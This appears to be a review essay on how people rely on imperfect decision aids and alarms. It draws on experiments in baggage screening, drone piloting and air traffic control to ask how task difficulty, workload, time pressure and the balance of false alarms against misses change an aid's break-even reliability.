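The students followed the aid less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues had predicted the opposite, assuming that people who find a problem hard will look for help and may even keep relying on an aid when they would do better alone. The researchers suggest that the students noticed the aid's errors and lost trust in it, or were overconfident about their own ability to solve hard problems.

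The hard problems came with more wrong advice, and students followed 56.6% of wrong advice compared with 75.3% of right advice. That alone could account for about half of the 16-point drop in compliance. But compliance with right advice also fell significantly between medium and hard problems, so the students were not just catching errors.

The result does not rule out that people depend more on an aid of constant quality when problems are harder. In this experiment, the aid got worse as the problems got harder, so the students had good reason to follow it less. Because the experiment had no unaided group, it cannot show whether they followed the aid too little on the hard problems, where it was right only 58% of the time.

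The distances are also inconclusive. Harder problems involved ships on closer courses, so smaller distances may not result from ignoring advice. Oddly, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The researchers defined the right turn by efficiency and navigation rules as well as safety, and a break-even point for safety can't be found using an aid whose errors don't bring ships closer together.

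Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. The confidence values were not very informative because they differed only slightly between poor advice and perfect advice. They ranged from 65% to 69% on hard problems, where 58% of the advice was right, and from 75% to 80% on easy ones, where all of it was right.

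People may also respond more to how hard a task seems than to how hard it is. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, let participants choose whether to use an aid. In a warehouse task with two levels of difficulty, difficulty did not affect that choice. In a ship-detection task with four levels, where participants looked for hostile ships, use of the aid differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, perceived workload affected the choice. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Schwark and colleagues (2010), whose participants used an aid more when the experimenters labelled a search task as difficult, whether or not it was.

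### Errors on easy cases

Seeing an aid fail on easy cases can make people less willing to rely on it for hard ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

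An aid that gets an easy case wrong may still do well on a hard one, because different cases can be hard for machines and for people. Users who expect an aid to do even worse on hard cases, as a person often would, reject its advice where they most need it. Two aids with the same overall reliability can therefore differ in value if only one makes obvious mistakes. Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling users about an aid's specific limitations, so that they can judge when it is likely to be more accurate than they are.

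When a case is hard enough, people may be unable to tell a true alert from a false one. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested professional screeners on bombs hidden in notebooks and other electrical devices. The aid caught 75% of the bombs and had a false alarm rate of 9%, which made it 90% reliable. Only 4.2% of the images contained a bomb, so about one alert in four was true.

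When the devices were in separate trays, screeners found more bombs with the aid than without it. When the devices were inside packed bags, screeners ignored many alerts and missed many bombs, including most of those that the aid had not marked. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the aid still helped on this harder task, because the only unaided group searched trays.

### Novices gained from an aid that did little for screeners

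Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared certified screeners with students who had never searched X-ray images. Both groups looked for guns and knives, which were in half the bags. In each group, 15 people worked alone and 15 had an aid that was 75% reliable. Those with the aid could choose a general warning, a frame around the suspected item, or no support.

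The accuracy figures in the table are estimates from each group's average sensitivity and readiness to report a weapon.

| | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Screeners' sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Weapons that novices located | 42% | 57% |
| Weapons that screeners located | 74% | 78% |
| Novices' accuracy (estimated) | 68% | 76% |
| Screeners' accuracy (estimated) | 85% | 87% |

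The aid significantly increased the novices' sensitivity but not the screeners'. The difference between those two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so sensitivity alone is weak evidence that novices benefited more. The evidence from locating weapons is stronger (p = 0.009).

The screeners' estimated accuracy rose slightly with the aid, mostly because they were more willing to report a weapon. That helped because half of the bags in the test held a weapon, and the screeners had been too reluctant to report them. At an airport, where weapons are very rare, the same change would mainly produce more false alarms.

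The aid did not measurably worsen the screeners' performance either, but the experiment was too small to find their break-even point. With 15 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.2 in d′ to a gain of nearly 0.3. Three of the screeners given the aid chose not to use it at all, which would have diluted any effect.

It is also unclear whether the aid was less accurate than the screeners. The aid always gave an alert when a weapon was present, but it sometimes pointed to the wrong object. The researchers counted those cases as errors, even though the aid was right that the bag held a weapon. The aid was therefore more than 75% reliable at the screeners' task, which was to decide whether a bag held a weapon.

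The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the novices did. They reported a weapon after 76% of its alerts, compared with 58% for novices, and cleared the bag 96% of the time when it gave no alert, compared with 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions. But someone who is usually right will often agree with an aid that is usually right, so frequent agreement among experts doesn't show that the aid influenced them.

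Trained screeners find guns and knives fairly easy to detect, and the researchers note that the results might differ for harder targets. The scanner experiment that CASRA describes included such targets. In *Automation reliability, human-machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) report that the scanners added little on targets that the 122 professional screeners detected well by themselves, but that scanners with higher sensitivity helped a lot on targets the screeners often missed. Experts can therefore benefit greatly from an aid when a particular task is hard for them.

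### Experiments that varied difficulty and reliability separately

To see whether difficulty shifts the break-even point, researchers have to test better and worse aids at each level of difficulty. The 2020 scanner experiment did this, as did *Leaving money on the table*, in which each participant worked at one level of difficulty with one aid.

People doing hard tasks can waste more of an aid's value than people doing easy tasks and still gain more from it, so the wide gap between actual and best possible performance on the hardest task in the second experiment doesn't show that the aid helped least there. Under the formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, ideal use of an 80% reliable aid adds about 12 percentage points to the accuracy of someone who is right 69% of the time alone, and less than 2 points for someone who is right 93% of the time. Moving the criterion only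 half as far as it should go reduces the first person's gain by about 2 points and the second person's by less than half a point.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the break-even point. In each of their two experiments, 36 students had up to two seconds to judge whether a shape was more like a circle or an ellipse. Shapes near the middle of the range were harder to judge. The students worked without an aid, with an 82% reliable aid and with a 50% reliable aid, and learned after each trial whether they had been right. A different cartoon figure represented each aid. Each condition had its own session in Experiment 1, while all three appeared in random order within a session in Experiment 2.

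The table compares each aid with no aid. The Experiment 1 accuracy figures for the 50% aid are approximate because they come from subtracting rounded differences.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 82% aid, accuracy on hard items | +1 point, not significant | Significantly higher (d = 0.63) |
| 82% aid, accuracy on easy items | −0.7 points, not significant | No significant difference |
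| 50% aid, accuracy on hard items | About −1 point | Slightly lower (d = 0.16), not significant |
| 50% aid, accuracy on easy items | About −0.4 points | No significant difference |
| 82% aid, response time | No significant difference | Slower (d = 0.12) |
| 50% aid, response time | Slower (d = 0.29) | Slower (d = 0.31) |

The 50% aid slowed people in both experiments without significantly lowering their accuracy. With two answers to choose from, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so participants spent extra time on information that could not help them. In Experiment 2, even the 82% aid slowed them slightly, but it made them more accurate on hard items, so an aid can be above the break-even point for accuracy and below it for speed.

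Zhang and colleagues also calculated a measure of efficiency from the whole distribution of response times. In Experiment 1, people used the aids more efficiently on hard items than on easy ones, but in Experiment 2 difficulty made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people need to work with one aid for a while to learn how much to rely on it. They write in their discussion that Experiment 2 showed no significant effect of reliability on accuracy, although they found a clear one in their analysis.

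Experiment 1 probably understates how much harm an aid can do, because the researchers excluded four participants who were wrong on more than half of the hard items for which the 82% aid gave wrong advice. They took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. But an aid can do the most harm to people who follow it without thinking, and real workplaces have such people too.

Advice had more influence on hard items. In Experiment 1, people were 8 points more accurate after right advice than after wrong advice on hard items, but only 4 points more accurate on easy ones. A harder task can therefore increase both the gain from a good aid and the loss from a bad one, so a larger gain from a good aid does not necessarily mean a lower break-even point.

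For hard items, linear interpolation between the results for the 50% and 82% reliable aids puts the break-even point at about 66% reliability in Experiment 1 and 56% in Experiment 2. Both estimates are rough because they depend on small losses with the 50% aid that may be due to chance. On easy items, even the 82% aid did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. These results are consistent with a lower break-even point for harder tasks when the aid is equally reliable on easy and hard items, but two levels of reliability are too few to measure the size of the shift.

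## How a second task changes the cost of a poor aid

A task can be hard in itself, like finding a bomb in a packed bag, or hard because the person is doing something else at the same time. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) counts both as workload. The two differ because a pilot with a second task may be able to read a gauge but not be looking at it.

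According to the usual account, a second task makes a poor aid worse because it takes attention away from the raw data, such as the gauge or the X-ray image. People then check the raw data less often and follow the aid more, so their decisions include errors they would have caught with more time.

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high, and took this as a sign that busy people depend more on their aids. They compared a poor aid to a "concrete life preserver", which someone struggling to stay afloat clings to even though it pulls them under.

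The acceptance-rate formula shows why an aid's reliability should matter more to busy people. Imagine someone who is right 90% of the time alone. When they disagree with the aid, they accept 60% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Each ten-point increase in the aid's reliability then adds 2.4 points to their accuracy. If a second task lowers their unaided accuracy to 80% and leaves so little time for checking that they accept 90% of the advice they disagree with, right or wrong, the same increase adds 9 points.

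A second task can strengthen the effect of reliability without raising the break-even point. In this example, r* rises from 75% to 80% because the person can no longer tell good advice from bad. But if the second task had also lowered their unaided accuracy to 65%, r* would have fallen to 65%. As with a harder task, the break-even point depends on whether people lose more of their ability to judge the advice or to manage without it.

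### Losses appeared only when people had several tasks

Rein and colleagues noted whether the people in each comparison had one task or several, but did not analyse the two groups separately. They did suggest that the number of tasks might change the effect of reliability. Sorting their 34 comparisons this way gives a striking result:

| | One task | Several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19 | 15 |
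| Comparisons in which people did worse with the aid | 0 | 9 |
| Average reliability, all aids | 84% | 68% |
| Average effect (d), all aids | 1.81 | −0.42 |
| Average reliability, aids between 67% and 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Average effect (d), aids between 67% and 80% | 1.68 | 0.20 |
| Rise in d for each ten points of reliability | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Reliability at which the fitted line crosses zero | none | about 77% |

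The aids in the experiments with several tasks were less reliable on average, which could explain some of the difference. But even among aids of similar reliability, people with one task gained far more. The slopes are also consistent with Wickens and Dixon's finding that reliability matters more under high workload.

This is still weak evidence for a break-even point of 77%. Ten of the 15 comparisons in the last column come from the two experiments that produced all the losses, and the experiments differed in much more than the number of tasks. A fairer test would vary workload within one experiment.

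### Drone pilots with a failing alert

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports one of those two experiments, which was actually a pair of studies with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through a series of mission legs while searching the ground for targets and watching gauges for system failures. An auditory alert covered only the gauges. Dixon and Wickens compared alerts that were 100%, 80% and about 60% reliable with an unaided baseline.

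With the weakest alerts, false alarms went with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Rein and colleagues give two effect sizes for each kind of alert:

| Alert | Effects compared with no alert (d) |
|---|---|
| About 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | −0.78 (significant), −0.42 |
| About 60% reliable, mostly misses | −0.43, −0.68 (significant) |
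| 80% reliable | −0.33, −0.02 |

Rein and colleagues found one significant loss for each of the weakest alerts. They do not say which task each effect was on, but the losses fit what Dixon and Wickens describe. The 80% alert did not help significantly on either measure. Dixon and Wickens concluded that an aid has to be fairly reliable to help with all of a person's tasks.

These figures combine quiet and busy moments. Wickens and colleagues separated the two in an eye-tracking study that used a similar simulator. They recruited 39 student pilots, but judging by their statistics, only about 30 entered the main analyses, with seven or eight in each of four groups. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. The other two had alerts that the researchers call 60% reliable, because each made four errors over ten system failures. One alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure,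 and the other gave one false alarm and missed three. This calculation leaves out the times when the alerts were correctly silent, so their overall accuracy would be higher.

Some failures occurred while the pilot was only keeping the drone on course ("quiet" moments in the table), and others while the pilot was using the camera to inspect a target ("busy" moments). Each failure lasted 30 seconds. If the pilot had not reported it by then, a loud alarm signaled the miss.

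| | No alert | 100% reliable | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, quiet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, quiet | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges, quiet | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

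In quiet moments, even the 60% alerts more than halved response times, and nobody missed a failure. In busy moments, pilots with the same alerts missed about half the failures, while pilots with no alert missed 8%. The difference between quiet and busy moments was highly significant for both accuracy and speed, though each pilot saw only ten failures in all.

The image of a drowning person clinging to the aid fits only some of these results, because pilots whose alert gave frequent false alarms made errors by following it too little. The alert sounded for nine of the ten failures, so if these pilots had obeyed it every time, they would have caught about 90% of them. In busy moments they caught 42%, because they responded too slowly or not at all. They took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alert.

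Pilots whose alert erred mostly by missing failures looked at the gauges within 4 seconds when it did sound. Since it sounded for only seven failures in ten, their 58% detection rate suggests that when they were busy, they rarely noticed the failures it missed. That is closer to the usual account, in which people depend on an aid and repeat its errors. But in quiet moments these pilots spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no alert did, so they didn't trust its silence. They seem to have stopped checking only when they were busy.

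Wickens and colleagues also estimate that pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert spent about 7.5 seconds studying the gauges before responding, which they calculate from the extra delays in looking and responding. That estimate may be unreliable. Unaided pilots took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to report a failure, so the two averages cannot cover the same failures.

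### Do people protect the other task?

If people protect their other tasks, a poor aid should mostly harm performance on the task it is meant to help with. In the eye-tracking study, the pilots protected their most important task, flying to assigned targets and reporting on them. The quality of the alert made little difference to how well they did this.

While flying, the pilots also had to spot small camouflaged targets on the ground. In quiet moments, pilots with no alert found 89% of these, those with the perfect alert 82%, those with frequent false alarms 75%, and those with frequent misses 61%. The groups were small, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The group with frequent misses also spent the smallest share of their time looking at the camera image, which would make sense if they were busy checking the gauges that the alert was supposed to monitor.

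Schuler found a clearer case of people protecting one task at the expense of another. Participants who searched for threats while keeping a cursor on target gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to the cursor. Dixon and colleagues found a counterexample, in which an alert with frequent false alarms made students worse at both the gauge and joystick tasks.

Wickens and Colcombe varied the difficulty of the second task, which was to keep a cursor inside a rectangle with a joystick. This task was stable in some conditions and unstable in others. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did it while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles of their own. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an alert that was about 75% reliable warned of conflicts. The researchers told the pilots to give slightly more weight to the joystick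 task.

Making the joystick task unstable nearly doubled the tracking error in both experiments, but had no significant overall effect on how well pilots told conflicts from safe passes. It slowed their responses to conflicts only in the first experiment. So a harder second task did not necessarily make people worse at the aided task. But pilots had several seconds to judge each aircraft and could glance at the display between corrections to the cursor. The drone pilots had less freedom to do this while operating a camera.

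The kind of error the alert made affected both tasks. In the first experiment, false alarms and misses were equally common. In the second, false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one, tracking error was about 11% lower, and pilots were much better at detecting conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain these differences, and the two experiments used different pilots.

The cockpit experiments also included an alert with an intermediate "maybe" level. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that information about an aid's confidence should help, but their participants had only one task. Using that information takes attention, and busy people have little to spare. In the first cockpit experiment, the extra level sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard. In the second, it made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard.

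These results suggest that people protect whichever task they consider most important. They may protect the second task, the aided task or neither. An evaluation that measures only the aided task can therefore miss much of the harm a poor aid does, or count a sensible choice to attend to something else as a loss.

### Imperfect aids that still helped busy people

A weak aid can still help when workload is high. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) again had people operate a simulated drone while doing a second task, but this time the aid helped them look for military targets that were very hard to see. An aid that was only 60% reliable improved performance.

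The most likely reason is that people did the aided task poorly on their own. In the eye-tracking study, by contrast, unaided pilots caught 92% of failures even when busy, so a weak alert could add little. The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain, since Rein and colleagues rejected a 2005 report by the same three researchers, possibly on the same experiment, because its unaided condition was not properly comparable.

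The researchers also varied which task participants had to put first. When the aid gave frequent false alarms, directing more attention to the aided task made performance worse.

*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment with an aid that detected conflicts and suggested how to resolve them. Twelve participants worked with medium traffic and 12 with heavy traffic, and all of them also worked without the aid. The aid was unreliable in two of the four conditions, and its errors involved a second conflict that arose either earlier or later.

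The aid improved performance and reduced workload in both medium and heavy traffic, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much, and their performance did not suffer. An aid that suggests a solution saves more work than an alarm, which only gives the user something else to investigate. The experiment had only 12 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two traffic levels.

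### Time pressure without a second task

Time pressure also limits how much people can check. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes a simulated drone task in which people searched for targets with aids of different reliability. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which fits the usual account.

Depending more on an aid can improve performance if the aid is good. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better. The later paper suggests that time pressure helps in this way only when targets are hard to find.

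*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) did not find that benefit. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and time pressure lowered performance in all three groups. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure lowered performance only in the group without an aid.

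Both aids, even the less reliable one, offset the effect of time pressure in the second experiment. Whether the advice comes before or after the search may matter, because people who have already searched the image can compare the advice with their own opinion. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

A more recent experiment also gave the advice second. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with the faces disappearing after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer from a system that was right on 92.3% of pairs, and answered again. The system improved accuracy at all three time limits, most of all at 2 seconds, but when it was wrong, it made people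 less accurate at every limit.

An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not significant, probably because people did so well without help. Hua and colleagues tested only one level of reliability, so their results don't show whether time pressure would also make a poor system more harmful. Time pressure is not enough to make an aid useful, since Rieger and colleagues' novices did worse with theirs even though they had only 5 or 10 seconds per bag.

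### Break-even points at low and high workload

None of these experiments measured separate break-even points for low and high workload. The cockpit experiments had no unaided condition, and Hua and colleagues did not vary reliability. Rieger and Manzey included an unaided group and varied both reliability and time pressure, but they tested only two levels of reliability, which is too few to trace how the benefit changes.

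The eye-tracking study comes closest. In quiet moments, the break-even reliability for response time was below 60%, since both 60%-reliable alerts made pilots faster. A break-even point for accuracy can't be calculated because every group detected every failure. In busy moments, the break-even point was between 60% and 100% for both measures. Linear interpolation between the results at those two levels gives estimates of 92% to 94% for accuracy and 73% to 86% for response time, depending on which kind of error the alert made.

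Those estimates are very rough, because they rest on a few pilots and the relationship may not be linear. They also use the researchers' own measure of reliability, which doesn't count the times the aid was correctly silent. The direction of the shift is much better supported than its size. An engineer who tested the 60% reliable alerts only when workload was low would have found that they made pilots faster and caused no missed failures.

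## False alarms and misses do different damage

The two imperfect alerts in the drone study by Wickens and colleagues made the same number of errors, but pilots responded slowly to the one that gave frequent false alarms and quickly to the one that mostly missed failures. Both kinds of error lower reliability equally, so a reliability figure can't show this difference.

### How designers trade one error for the other

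Changing an aid's alert cutoff to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. Wickens and Colcombe point out that designers usually choose a cutoff that makes the aid alert readily, because they assume that misses do more harm.

Two aids with the same reliability can therefore fail in opposite ways. In the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, half of the images contained the target. A red cue meant "target" and a green cue meant "no target". The predictive values of the two weaker sets of cues imply roughly these results for every 100 images:

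| | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 46 | 35 |
| Misses | 4 | 15 |
| False alarms | 15 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 35 | 46 |
| Reliability | 81% | 81% |
| Red cues that were right | 75% | 90% |
| Green cues that were right | 90% | 75% |

The last row is the negative predictive value, the share of an aid's "no event" judgments that are correct. For an alarm, it is the share of silent periods in which no event occurs.

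### Meyer's account of how people should respond

Joachim Meyer argued in papers from 2001 and 2004 that compliance and reliance should depend on different predictive values. Someone who has heard an alert needs to know how likely the event is, given the alert. This is the positive predictive value, and it does not depend on how often silence is wrong. Someone who has heard no alert needs to know how likely it is that all is well, which is the negative predictive value.

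With the false-alarm-prone cues, a target is present after 75% of red cues and 10% of green ones, so an ideal user would check the image carefully after a red cue and mostly accept a green one. With the miss-prone cues, a target is present after 90% of red cues and 25% of green ones, so an ideal user would accept red cues and check the image after green ones.

When people have a second task, this account also predicts which task each type of error will harm. False alarms should make people slower or less willing to act on alerts, which harms the aided task. Misses should make them watch the raw data while the aid is silent, which takes attention away from the second task. If the aid never misses anything, people should be able to ignore the raw data until it gives an alert, however many false alarms it gives.

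### Two alerts that were each 60% reliable

Dixon and colleagues tested these predictions in their joystick-and-gauge experiment. They divided 32 students into four groups of eight, and later excluded one from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. To spot a failure, students had to add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then compare the total with a target and a tolerance that changed on every trial.

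The false-alarm-prone alert detected all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone alert detected only 8 failures but gave no false alarms. Each was right on 48 of the 80 trials. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether their response was correct.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
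|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Effects compared with no alert (d) | – | – | −2.23, −2.37 | −1.01, 0.37 |

The effects in the last row come from Rein and colleagues, who do not say which measure each one refers to. Only the two large losses were significant. Dixon and colleagues give the tracking errors of 131 and 98 the other way round in their text, but they also say the group with the perfect alert tracked better, so they probably swapped the figures by mistake.

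Students caught most of the alerts' errors, but they reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms and overlooked 5% of the failures that the miss-prone alert missed. Their responses imply an accuracy of about 82% with the false-alarm-prone alert and 89% with the miss-prone one. The unaided students' sensitivity corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%.

The misses affected people as Meyer's account predicts. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). They knew it never gave false alarms, so they had no reason to doubt it when it sounded. But they couldn't assume that silence meant nothing was wrong, and they tracked worse than students with the perfect alert.

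The false alarms lowered compliance, also as predicted. Students still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge. Unexpectedly, the false alarms lowered reliance too. Students' tracking suffered even before an alert sounded, although the absence of an alert always meant that nothing was wrong.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- The false-alarm-prone alert sounded on 72 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect alert, and sudden sounds pull attention away from other tasks.
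- People notice a false alarm immediately but may discover a miss late or never, so false alarms may lead them to think that the whole system is bad.
- Students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert more quickly, although in fact they took longer to respond.

The third reason deserves more weight than the slow responses suggest. The alert sounded on nine trials out of ten, and nearly half of those alerts were false. Even someone who fully trusted that no alert meant no problem had good reason to check the gauge early, because another doubtful alert was probably seconds away. People have no such reason when an alarm sounds once a week, so the experiment may overstate how much false alarms reduce reliance in other settings.

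### Are false alarms worse because people notice them more?

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, tested the second explanation by making false alarms and misses equally conspicuous. False alarms still did more damage. The difference shrank when the aid no longer presented its false alarms as explicit warnings, which suggests that people give more weight to an explicit false warning than to a failure to warn.

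The cues in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues were also equally conspicuous, since every image came with a red or green cue and participants learned after each image whether they had been right. Participants lost ten points for either a miss or a false alarm. The researchers assigned 60 students to four sets of cues so they could lower one predictive value from 95% to 75% while holding the other at 90%.

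Students complied with red cues as much as before when green cues became less accurate. But when red cues became less accurate, students stopped relying on green cues, even though 90% of those were still right. Overall reliability fell from about 92% to 81% in both comparisons, so it can't explain the difference.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that reliance is fragile whatever kind of error the aid makes. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, and so stop relying on the aid's silence whenever they lose trust in it. They cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately, while the share of true alerts had to fall further before compliance dropped. If this explanation is right, misses can damage trust as much as false alarms do.

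A change in behaviour also doesn't always affect performance. In the blurred-digit experiment, sensitivity did not differ significantly between students with the weaker false-alarm-prone cues and those with the weaker miss-prone cues (p = 0.78). *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) tried to replicate the greater harm from false alarms with a simulated baggage search. People with a miss-prone aid reported targets faster, but there was no general difference between the two kinds of error in speed or accuracy. In both experiments, people had only one task.

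### Experiments in which misses did more damage

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers in a simulation of future traffic in which some aircraft chose their own routes and were not the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Their performance fell when the aid was imperfect, and it tended to fall further with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

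In a 2010 journal article that Rein and colleagues used in their analysis, the false-alarm-prone aid improved certified controllers' performance significantly (d = 0.49), while the miss-prone aid made almost no difference (d = 0.07). Both aids made one error for every three conflicts, a false alarm in the first case and a miss in the second. Their listed reliabilities, 75% and 67% respectively, differ only because the calculation leaves out correct rejections, so a false alarm adds to the number of events and a miss does not.

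In these results, neither imperfect aid made controllers perform worse than they did with no aid. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, cite the 2010 article for "serious negative effects" of both false alarms and misses. That is presumably true in comparison with a reliable aid.

The student pilots in the experiments by Wickens and Colcombe also did better at both tasks when the cockpit alert gave more false alarms, although they complied with it less. Waiting may have helped, because an aircraft's path becomes easier to judge as it comes closer. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge task, the failure was already complete when the alert sounded, so hesitating only delayed the response. However, in Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with similar cockpit alerts, higher false alarm rates made people worse at the second task.

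Experts at work may also respond differently from students. Ruskin and colleagues describe a 2009 study of air traffic records that found no strong evidence that false alarms led controllers to ignore conflict alerts or respond late. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared. Such alerts may be a nuisance, but they are not evidence that controllers distrust the system.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, a gas alarm had been disabled for a year because the crew did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Disabling an alarm reduces its hit rate to zero, but experiments usually don't measure this harm because participants can't switch the alarm off.

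### What graded alarms can do

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, uses two or more cutoffs instead of one to show how likely an alert is to be true. Strong evidence might trigger "danger", weaker evidence might trigger "possible danger", and very weak evidence might trigger nothing. If most false alarms fall into the middle grade, people can check those alerts and still act at once on the top grade.

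*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) compared graded aids with a binary one. The 115 students searched samples of five simulated cells for one abnormal shape, which was present in half of the samples. Each aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 2, but the graded aids gave no verdict when the evidence fell between two cutoffs. The last two columns follow from each aid's sensitivity and cutoffs.

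| Aid | Samples with a verdict | Verdicts that were right | Hits per 100 samples | False alarms per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% | 42 | 8 |
| Graded, cutoffs close together | 82% | 90% | 37 | 4 |
| Graded, cutoffs further apart | 64% | 94% | 30 | 2 |
| Graded, cutoffs furthest apart | 47% | 96% | 23 | 1 |

Grading removed up to seven of the eight false alarms, but it also removed up to 19 of the 42 hits and left students to judge more samples alone. Students with an aid did significantly better than those without one (p < 0.001). Students with graded aids did slightly better than those with the binary aid, but not significantly (p = 0.15). The distance between the cutoffs made no reliable difference either.

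The binary aid made as many misses as false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether grading offsets the harm from an aid that gives too many false alarms. Swanson reviews studies that bear on this more directly. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found in 2009 that a graded alarm led to better decisions than a binary one when the system was prone to false alarms, but not when it was prone to misses. In another 2009 study, people relied more on a binary false-alarm-prone aid than on a graded one, though relying less on a poor aid can be sensible.

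Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to cockpit alerts. This is not surprising, because the top-level alerts were true about as often as ordinary binary ones. In their second experiment, 72% of the binary alerts were true (42 of 58), compared with 71% of the top-level alerts (30 of 42) and half of the "maybe" alerts. Pilots therefore had no more reason to trust a top-level alert than a binary one, and they had an extra kind of message to interpret. In the first experiment, 78% of the binary alerts and 81% of the top-level alerts were true.

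### Whether each kind of error has its own break-even point

Neither false alarm rate nor hit rate dependably predicted an aid's benefit in Rein and colleagues' analysis, although the line they fitted to false alarm rates crosses zero benefit at 51%. Their results therefore give little support for replacing a single minimum reliability with a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum hit rate, even if false alarms do more damage than misses.

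Individual studies in their analysis also contradict any such limits. In a driving experiment by Lehto and colleagues, an alert with a false alarm rate of 47% improved performance by about one standard deviation. Hitchcock and colleagues' cues helped people despite catching only 40% of the collision courses. People performed worse with one of Dixon and Wickens's drone alerts, even though it caught 94% of failures. The people in the driving and collision-course experiments had only one task, whereas the drone pilots had several.

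A fixed limit for each error would not work even within a single task, because the two rates trade off against each other. Suppose that half of all cases are events, and that an aid changes people's accuracy by the following amounts:

| Aid's judgment | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hit | +10 points |
| Miss | −10 points |
| Correct rejection | +5 points |
| False alarm | −20 points |

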